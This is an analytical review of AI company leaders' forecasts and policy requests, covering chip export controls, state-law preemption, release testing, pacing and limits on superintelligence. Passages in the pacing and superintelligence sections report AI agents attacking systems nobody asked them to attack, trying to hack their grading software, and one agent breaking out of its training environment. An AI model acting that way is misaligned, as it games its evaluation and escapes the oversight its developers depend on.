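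Some critics objected to the goal more than to the reasoning. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice as one between living under all-powerful American-owned AI and living under all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributed the chip controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. Amodei had written that he wanted to deny China military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's medical and scientific benefits. He did not explain how a country without the chips would get those benefits if it had to rely on its rivals for them.

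### Stolen models, cheaper training and Chinese chips

Chip controls might not achieve their goal if models can be stolen, because a spy who copies a finished model does not need the chips that trained it. Amodei did not discuss theft in the DeepSeek essay, and he took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the output of Western models. Nine days earlier, *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had recommended better protection for data centres and high-risk models. Amodei discussed espionage soon after the essay in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Anthropic asked for help with laboratory security in its March letter.

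Chip controls could partly limit the harm from a stolen model. Under Amodei's definition of powerful AI, running the millions of copies in his "country of geniuses" takes a computing cluster about as large as the one that trained the model. A thief with 50,000 chips could therefore run only about a twentieth as many copies as an owner with a million. That would matter a great deal for an economy or an army, but much less to someone who needed a few copies to design a pathogen, so chip controls are a weak defence against that danger.

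A second objection is that better methods can replace chips, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded. Amodei argued that American and Chinese companies would both use efficiency gains like DeepSeek's to train larger models, and that the side with more chips would stay ahead.

This argument works if what matters is who leads, but it works less well if what matters is a fixed level of ability, because on Amodei's own figures the cost of reaching any given level falls by three quarters each year. If powerful AI first needs a million chips, the same ability would need 250,000 after one year and 50,000 after a little more than two, which is how many DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. The real delay might be longer, since some of the yearly gain probably comes from better chips that China could not buy. Still, the controls would seem to delay China by a few years at most, and the value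 of that delay depends on whether an early lead lasts.

The third objection is that China will make its own chips. Amodei and Pottinger had answered a version of this in the op-ed. They wrote that Huawei's best AI chips were much weaker than Nvidia's, and that they knew of no significant cluster of them outside China, which suggested that Huawei could not meet even domestic demand. The head of ASML, the Dutch company that is the largest maker of chip-making machines, had said that restrictions on those machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips. Amodei and Pottinger concluded that other countries would accept American conditions because they had no better alternative.

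But the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking. A hostile opinion article, RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), argued that by withholding its chips the United States had given its rivals a reason to build their own infrastructure, when it should have been making them dependent on American products. A country cannot build an advanced chip industry in two years, so this objection hardly matters if powerful AI arrives in 2026 or 2027, but it could matter a lot if powerful AI takes until the late 2030s.

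Anthropic has not softened its position. Tarun Chhabra, a former National Security Council official who joined the company, testified to the Senate in December 2025 that if senators took away a single point, it should be the importance of access to advanced chips (Chhabra, 2025). In a later paper on American leadership, Anthropic again described two possible worlds, this time for 2028, and credited the democracies' lead in computing partly to export controls.

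### The New York Times op-ed on state laws

Amodei's next op-ed, published in the New York Times on 5 June 2025, opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. He called the measure shortsighted and overbroad, according to Edwards (2025), in the Ars Technica article *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Anthropic's March letter had not asked Washington to override the states.

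The timing claim was central to the objection. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as writing that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". A ten-year freeze would therefore stop the states from responding for longer than anyone could foresee. This claim is much vaguer than the one in the Wall Street Journal, because people could disagree about whether AI had fundamentally changed the world by June 2027. But the argument against the freeze needs less precision, since anyone who thinks that AI might change greatly within a decade has a reason to reject a ten-year freeze, even if they think Amodei's two years is far too short.

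Amodei asked Congress for a federal transparency standard instead of the moratorium, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. Developers of the most capable models would have to disclose how they test them and how they address the risks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025), the standard would write into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did voluntarily. Those companies would have had to change little. The main effect would have been to stop them from quietly abandoning the practices and to bind any competitor that had never adopted them. The proposal was also firmer on disclosure than the March letter.

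### *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei published this 20,000-word essay on 26 January 2026. It covered the dangers of AI, as a companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had covered the benefits. He wanted to "jolt people awake", and complained that the opportunities of AI now drove political decisions and that many American policymakers denied there were any risks.

Amodei wrote that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. This forecast was more careful than the one in the Wall Street Journal op-ed because it gave separate confidence levels, and he also explained his reasons, which the op-ed had not done. He said AI had improved steadily for a decade, and some of the best engineers he knew were handing almost all their programming to it. AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, which sped up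 work on the next models. He thought AI might be able to build its successor on its own within one or two years.

The last of these reasons matters most, because AI that speeds up its own development could advance much faster than past trends suggest. It was also the hardest for outsiders to check in January 2026, because Amodei was describing what he had seen inside his own company. Writing more code also does not necessarily improve models at the same rate.

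Amodei's requests were modest compared with his warnings. He compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thought a competent adviser might call it the most serious national security threat in a century. He asked governments for "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence justified stronger ones. He wrote that regulation often backfires and that people who doubt the risks might be right. i-SCOOP, a technology website, summarised his proposals as transparency laws and strict export controls, without a broad pause in development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings.

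### From disclosure to a power to block releases

Less than five months later, Amodei asked for much stronger rules. In June 2026, Anthropic released a proposal for federal legislation together with his *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. Axios reported the request under the headline *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

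Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The evaluator could be a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit the government's blocking power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

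Amodei gave two reasons for not having asked for this earlier. First, when AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology, few policymakers would consider anything beyond leaving companies alone, and transparency laws and chip controls "felt like all that was possible". Second, in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real problems. He said that this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort. He argued that transparency would provide the evidence for better laws later, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois in 2025 and early 2026.

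Amodei wrote that the evidence had since become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much frontier AI could threaten computer security, including at banks and in critical infrastructure.

This explanation fits what Amodei and his company had written beforehand. The March 2025 letter argued that the law should require testing if evidence of critical national security risks appeared. In January 2026 he wrote that much stronger action might be justified, but only after stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The explanation is more believable because these conditions were stated before he changed his position. The political reason is less flattering, because it implies that Amodei asked for less than he thought necessary while Washington was unreceptive. He did say that the earlier measures were "not enough".

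However, the evidence supports only part of the proposal. Mythos Preview showed a danger to computer security, but Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He was still asking for rules on those dangers ahead of the evidence, which he had advised against in January. A defender could answer that the law would only require tests, and that any model that passed could be sold.

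Amodei's timing claim had become conditional. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, counting from June 2026. He used the forecast mainly to argue that Congress had to start at once, because it can take several years to pass a law.

He also asked for a good deal that had nothing to do with testing:

- To protect workers, he proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.
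- He wanted drug regulators to prepare for a flood of new medicines, and to decide in advance when they would accept AI simulations in place of some experiments.
- He asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and for an end to the government's ability to buy Americans' personal data in bulk and analyse it.

Amodei went further on China than he had in 2025, calling for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He supported two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He rejected the view that America should spread its AI technology around the world as it had with the internet, because he thought AI would matter more than nuclear weapons.

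The Decoder, a technology news site, called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing" and noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, that same week. The Toda Peace Institute agreed with Amodei about the size of the danger but thought his remedy too narrow. It argued that if AI threatens everyone, rules must reach beyond one alliance, and the United Nations should help to verify and restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei wanted the coalition to grow, ideally to include the whole world, but countries would join on the founders' terms, and he offered China no reason to accept limits in the meantime.

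### The call to slow down

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they made their models more capable, and by September he wanted to include China. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them.

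In this essay, Amodei made a new kind of timing claim. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the lower figure, "as soon as six months". The forecast describes a specific event with a short deadline, so it is much easier to check than a claim about general intelligence. But Amodei claimed only that the takeover could happen, so if it hasn't happened by September 2027, he could say that the precautions worked.

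Amodei's plan had three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that they could now make good use of an extra year or two.

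The final part is a change from January 2025, when he hoped that only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. But he still supported the chip controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, described the plan as seeking cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls arguably matter more to this plan than to the original one, because the American lead shrinks if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not. Fewer chips in China would give the Americans more time to spare.

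In the November essay he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and set the pace of frontier development more generally, but he considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reported that he asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on Anthropic's competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also led with the delay.

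Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology newsletter. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He argues that a law is needed because a company that waited that long alone would fall behind rivals that did not. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before.

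## OpenAI's letter and Sam Altman's essays

OpenAI filed its comment letter on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, told the White House that America's AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence" but did not say when it would get there. The only deadline he gave was 2030, by which he said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. In most of the letter's 15 pages, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, chip exports to more countries, freedom to train on copyrighted works, public support for data centres, and faster government purchasing.

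### A claim without a date

Lehane did not define AGI, although OpenAI had at least two definitions. According to TIME, the company has historically meant "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, its chief executive, defined AGI more loosely in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. An AI could meet the looser definition well before it could do most paid work. Officials therefore could not tell from the letter what AGI would be able to do, or how soon it would come.

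In a footnote to the essay, Altman wrote that he did not mean his use of the term to alter the "definitions and processes" in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, which suggests that the term mattered in the two companies' agreements.

OpenAI was even vaguer in its web summary of the letter. OpenAI (2025) wrote of people's freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances", where Lehane had written "AGI". OpenAI may have wanted plainer words for general readers. A week earlier, Anthropic's web post had been firmer than its letter.

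The 2030 date is China's own target for leading the world in AI. It indicates how long America might have to defend its lead, but not when anyone will build AGI. Lehane did not write that AGI was due before 2030, but a reader could easily conclude that because he mentioned AGI and the 2030 target in the same sentence.

### The three principles

Lehane supported his claim of rapid progress with three "scaling principles":

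- The intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- Improving a model takes less and less time. Computers once needed about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark (a standard test), then five, and now one or two.

The first two come almost word for word from *Three Observations*. Altman's third observation was that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", and he concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. Lehane moved the claim about value into the first principle and put benchmarks third. He also changed the conclusion from one about investment to one about AI progress, writing that he saw no reason for the advances to stop soon.

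**The logarithm.** If intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain requires multiplying the budget by the same factor. Suppose that factor is ten and a company starts with a budget of $10 million:

| Equal gains in intelligence | Total cost | Extra cost of the latest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | – |
| 1 | $100 million | $90 million |
| 2 | $1 billion | $900 million |
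| 3 | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 4 | $100 billion | $90 billion |

The fourth gain is the same size as the first but costs a thousand times as much. Amodei's hypothetical coding example follows the same pattern, with each tenfold increase in spending adding 20 percentage points.

Taken alone, this law is a reason to stop spending at some point. If each gain were worth $1 billion, the first two would pay for themselves and the third would lose $8 billion. If each gain doubled the model's value, costs would still overtake value, because they rise tenfold each time. Altman's claim about value is important because "super-exponential" growth means that each gain multiplies value by more than the last one did, so value eventually outruns cost. But neither he nor Lehane offered evidence for it, and Lehane introduced it with "we believe". The scaling laws that he called "incredibly precise" relate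 computing power to a model's performance, but do not measure what that performance is worth.

**The price fall.** Lehane's example for the second principle was that the price per token fell about 150 times between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI released the two models 14 months apart. At tenfold a year, the expected fall over that period is:

10^(14/12) ≈ 15

The fall that Lehane reported was ten times larger. It equals about 73-fold a year, and at the tenfold rate it would have taken 26 months. Even if the period was 18 months, the tenfold rate would produce only a 32-fold fall. Moore's law, which Lehane described as a doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would give a 1.5-fold increase over 14 months.

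Lehane gave neither of the two prices. He may have been using the price of GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Amodei's comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over almost the same period, gave a fall of only about sixfold a year. Tenfold a year lies between the two results and may be a fair average, but the 150-fold example is poor evidence for it because the result depends heavily on which products one compares. Altman has kept to the tenfold figure. The AI Corner quotes him in 2026 as saying that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen a hundredfold in two years, which is equivalent to tenfold a year.

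Some of the apparent acceleration in the third principle probably comes from counting only the benchmarks that AI has already passed. If computers had beaten a test from 2023 by March 2025, they must have done so within little more than two years of its introduction. Harder tests from 2023 do not enter the average until computers beat them. Lehane did not list his benchmarks, so readers could not correct for this.

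Even if all three principles hold, they do not give a date for AGI. Suppose training costs fall tenfold a year, as Lehane said the cost of using AI does. A company with a constant budget would then make one of the gains in the table each year, and a company that also increased its spending tenfold each year would make two. Lehane did not say how many gains remained before AGI. The company with the growing budget would need one year if two remained and five years if ten did.

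### DeepSeek in the letter

Lehane thought DeepSeek's R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but important as "a gauge of the state of this competition". He wrote that DeepSeek showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He made this point just before his five groups of requests, so it supports all of them in a general way. In the detailed proposals, he named DeepSeek only once, on copyright, and otherwise based his arguments on China as a whole.

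| Request | Argument about China | Use of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | General point about the lead |
| Chip exports to more countries | China will pressure countries that need AI and infrastructure money to adopt its systems | An example of the systems they would adopt |
| Fair use | Chinese developers will train on whatever data they like | Its rapid progress shows that America's lead is not guaranteed |
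| Support for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by China | General point about the lead |
| Faster federal purchasing | China has ambitious targets for AI in government | General point about the lead |

Lehane also compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, without giving evidence for either, and warned that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. He added that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. That is a real concern for people who use DeepSeek's own service, but much less so for a company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers, because DeepSeek does not receive the data. The model itself could still have hidden flaws.

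### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI proposed protecting AI companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security. Lehane gave California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of the kind of state rule he wanted to override. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and participating companies would also receive classified intelligence about threats and an easier path to government contracts.

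Anthropic had asked for the same institute to be kept, but also thought the law should require testing if evidence of critical risks emerged. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could decline the tests, and it would give up little by doing so in a state with no law on frontier models. The White House could not have delivered the plan's main benefit, preemption of state laws, on its own. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption requires an act of Congress.

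**Chip exports.** OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the first, which held only 18. A country could enter tier one under OpenAI's proposal if it committed to "democratic AI principles" and chips were unlikely to leak from it. Tier two would hold only countries with a record of letting chips reach China or its allies. OpenAI also wanted to abolish the caps on how much computing power a country could import.

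Lehane used a sales term, "total addressable market", for the whole world except China and its few allies, and wanted the government to win over as much of it as possible. He defined the democratic principles loosely, as using AI in ways that promote more freedom for citizens, which would have given officials a lot of room to choose which countries to admit. OpenAI's position on China was closer to Anthropic's. The company supported the existing controls and suggested extending them to chips used for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, a description that fits Nvidia's H20.

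**Copyright.** Lehane called fair use "a matter of national security". If Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to state its views in court cases, make more of its data available, and stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies.

Even without fair use, a company could pay for a licence, and Lehane did not discuss what licences would cost or whether that cost would be enough to lose a race. DeepSeek is also an awkward example, since V3 stood out for how little computing it needed. Lehane elsewhere complained that the Communist Party treats violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". OpenAI would answer that training on copyrighted works is legal, but it wanted the government to help it establish that.

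OpenAI asked the government to support data centres with tax credits, loans and other credit support. It also asked for "offtake", a government commitment to buy computing power in advance, which makes it easier for builders to borrow. Lehane also proposed a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines, gas pipelines and fibre-optic cables, special zones with faster permits, and use of the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. He wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were already waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, which makes the need for public credit less obvious. He justified the request by saying that newcomers struggle to raise enough capital to compete with the large cloud companies.

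Lehane wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He proposed a faster route and suggested criteria for it, including American incorporation and an in-house model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would have qualified easily, but a small company building products on other firms' models might not have. He also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data and to speed up security clearances for frontier labs.

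### Altman's case before and after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 gave OpenAI a striking new example, but the company had been making many of the same arguments before R1 existed. In July 2024 Altman published an op-ed in the Washington Post, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reported that he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time". The op-ed also cited China's aim to lead in AI by 2030, in a passage reproduced by OODA Loop (2024). Altman asked for stronger security at AI companies, public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, and a "commercial diplomacy policy", a phrase that Lehane used repeatedly eight months later. In *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (Axios, 2024), he said that the democratic world needed to win.

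Altman was less consistent on timing. In "Reflections", a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and VentureBeat (2025) noted that the post gave no timeline. Later that month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025). He had also suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days is about five and a half years, and five thousand is nearly 14.

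He was much more definite with Congress. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, written for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office". Trump's term ends in January 2029, the same deadline Anthropic had given the White House for powerful AI. Altman recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, so the new forecast fell near the early end of Brockman's range.

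Altman also repeated Lehane's three principles in the testimony, but they do not explain how he arrived at the date. He used the looser definition of AGI again and called the term "weakly defined". When the forecast's deadline arrives in January 2029, people who agree on what AI can do may still disagree about whether it counts as AGI, and so about whether he was right.

Few people in the room would have heard the date. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Altman departed from his script to tell a story about growing up with computers in St. Louis, and the forecast appears only in his prepared statement. That statement also contained three smaller predictions, each easier to check:

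- In 2025, OpenAI "will" release tools for sophisticated software engineering and agents for real-world tasks such as making doctors' appointments.
- In 2026, AI "may" unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments.
- In 2027, AI-powered robots "could" take over routine physical tasks.

The verbs are more tentative for later dates, as one would expect from an honest forecaster, although the first prediction was partly an announcement of OpenAI's own products.

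Altman's position on regulation had changed considerably since 2023. That year, in a post on the governance of superintelligence, OpenAI had called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems. At the 2025 hearing, a senator asked each witness whether the United States needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards for AI. The executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave said yes. Altman said he did not think it was needed but that it could be helpful, though he agreed that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed the danger that ill-considered rules could slow American AI down, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a notable shift in stance.

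### Electricity and science

OpenAI wrote to the White House science office again on 27 October 2025, mainly about electricity. Lehane (2025) asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. He warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 while the United States added 51. Unlike Anthropic's 50 gigawatts, OpenAI's target was for the whole economy, including the replacement of old power plants.

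Lehane made an error that weakened his own argument. He wrote that China accounted for more than half of global growth and that the United States contributed 51 gigawatts, "or 12%". But 51 gigawatts is 12% of China's 429, not of the global total. If China's share of global growth was only a little over half, the American share was about 6% or 7%.

Lehane mentioned AGI in this letter only when describing OpenAI's mission, and did not claim it was approaching. He argued for building on the grounds of jobs, growth and competition with China. According to an internal OpenAI analysis, the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. OpenAI wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of essential parts. Lehane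 again proposed overriding state laws for companies that volunteered for federal testing, this time through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He added that states could still experiment with policies on child safety and education.

Two months later OpenAI made a more specific forecast. *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025) called 2026 "the Year of AI and Science" and predicted that AI would help shorten research cycles from days or weeks to hours. In May Altman had written only that AI "may" bring such breakthroughs in 2026. Park could point to results since then, including a cloning method, designed with GPT-5's help, that made one laboratory process 79 times more efficient. OpenAI asked the government to give researchers large-scale access to frontier AI and to consider buying computing power from projects like Stargate, and it stood to gain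 from both requests.

### Limits on superintelligence

In 2026 Altman wrote increasingly about superintelligence. He had earlier claimed that humanity was close to building it, but TechRadar found his language much softer by April. In *Our principles*, posted that month, Altman (2026) warned that a good outcome was "not guaranteed" and worried that a handful of companies might end up holding power over everyone else. He still gave some dates. According to TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a summary of his views, he expected data centres to hold more cognitive capacity than the world outside them by late 2028. That is close to the deadline he gave the Senate, but there is no agreed way to measure cognitive capacity.

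Altman's position on regulation changed more. In September 2026 he called for "pacing" AI development and described the right course as "a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though Altman insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly said in Outlook Business that AI companies could not deal with the risks alone and needed common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments.

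Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. The post also listed building an automated AI researcher, and using it to work on safety, under the first of the company's three main goals. OpenAI was therefore asking for standards while developing an ability that Amodei had listed among the four dangers an independent evaluator should test for.

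In October, Altman told employees about three ways the industry might develop AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips AI runs on.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but argued that it was still imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. OpenAI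 argued that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity gives some meaning to "intelligence", which Lehane had left undefined in his first principle. But a perplexity score alone does not show how a model compares with a person, or what it could do if it escaped control. OpenAI suggested basing the first threshold on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

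As written, the proposal goes well beyond the voluntary partnership of March 2025. But as Constantin pointed out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since having to prove safety before each step could slow a company down considerably if someone outside it judged the proof, though OpenAI has not said who would do so.

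## Companies that made similar requests without giving a date

Google filed its comment letter on 13 March 2025, the same day as OpenAI, and asked for many of the same things. The letter mentioned AGI once but did not say when it might arrive. IBM's letter, written two weeks earlier, made no claim about timing, and press accounts of the letters from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mention none. Large companies evidently thought they could ask for power lines, lighter rules and access to data without telling the government how soon AI would match human abilities.

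### Google's letter

Google raised AGI on page ten of its twelve-page letter, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). It wrote that recent advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", called for new federal work on American leadership and national security. It then asked the government to help test the most capable models, the only request it used AGI to support. Google left the term out of the summary on its website, and OpenAI also left it out of its own summary.

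In forecasting electricity use, Google wrote that the computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months and that the computing needed to run models would grow by orders of magnitude. It also cited a SemiAnalysis projection from March 2024 that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more in 2026 than in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 ten months after that projection, and Google acknowledged "significant efficiency improvements" in the interim without naming DeepSeek. Google used these trends only to ask for faster permits, more transmission lines and public help with the financial risk of new power technologies, whereas Amodei had used similar trends in computing to argue that AI would soon surpass almost everyone.

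On chips, Google objected that the Diffusion Rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google is one of the largest of these providers, and the rule limited where they could build. Google agreed with Anthropic that the Bureau of Industry and Security needed more resources, but it also wanted the bureau to issue export licences faster.

Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models and to allow copyright exceptions for training on publicly available material. Lehane had told the same office that America would lose the race with China without fair use. Google argued more modestly that the exceptions spare developers long, unpredictable negotiations with data owners, and that training does not significantly harm those owners. The Hollywood signatories disagreed about the harm, but neither of Google's arguments depends on what AI will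 be able to do in 2027.

Google wanted voluntary tests in which government experts would check frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other countries would accept the results, an arrangement Google called "test once, run everywhere". This would make use of knowledge that only governments have and save Google from repeating the tests in each market.

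Google also wanted to limit developers' liability. It proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took this to mean that Google did not want to be responsible if someone used a future version of Gemini, its AI model, to create a new pathogen. The principle makes sense for most uses, since the developer of a general model cannot see how a hospital or a bank sets it up. It works less well for weapons, because the developer decides what the model will refuse to help with.

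Part of the letter concerned ordinary commercial rivalry. Google urged agencies to buy from several suppliers, rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and fight anticompetitive licensing. Google named no company, but the main target was probably Microsoft, which dominates government office software.

### Meta and IBM on open models

Meta spent most of its letter defending open models, whose weights anyone can download. It had reason to worry because Anthropic had just asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". A company that posts a model online cannot easily stop people in particular countries from downloading it, so an export ban on open weights would come close to a ban on publishing them.

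Meta argued that such controls would take America out of the race and let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which the world builds. Meta (2024) had made the same case in March 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known, when it told NTIA, a Commerce Department agency then studying open models, that openness was the foundation of American technological leadership. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said of the gap that restrictions would leave: "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024)).

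Clegg's prediction looked right when a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a strong open model, within a year. But Meta had been free to release its own Llama models during that time, so American openness had not kept Chinese competitors out. Platformer also pointed out that Meta failed to mention researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Some months later, in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta sponsored, Meta's Joel Kaplan was still citing DeepSeek as evidence that America was "not leading by much".

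Meta also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Meta urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and complained that differing state rules raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Platformer found no use of the word "safety" in Meta's letter. The administration has since pressed Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

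IBM filed *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on 28 February, before any of the others. In it, Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer, also put open models first. IBM treated AI as a tool and wanted the government to regulate particular uses of it, such as decisions that affect people's rights, rather than the underlying technology. It conceded that the models themselves might need new rules "at some point".

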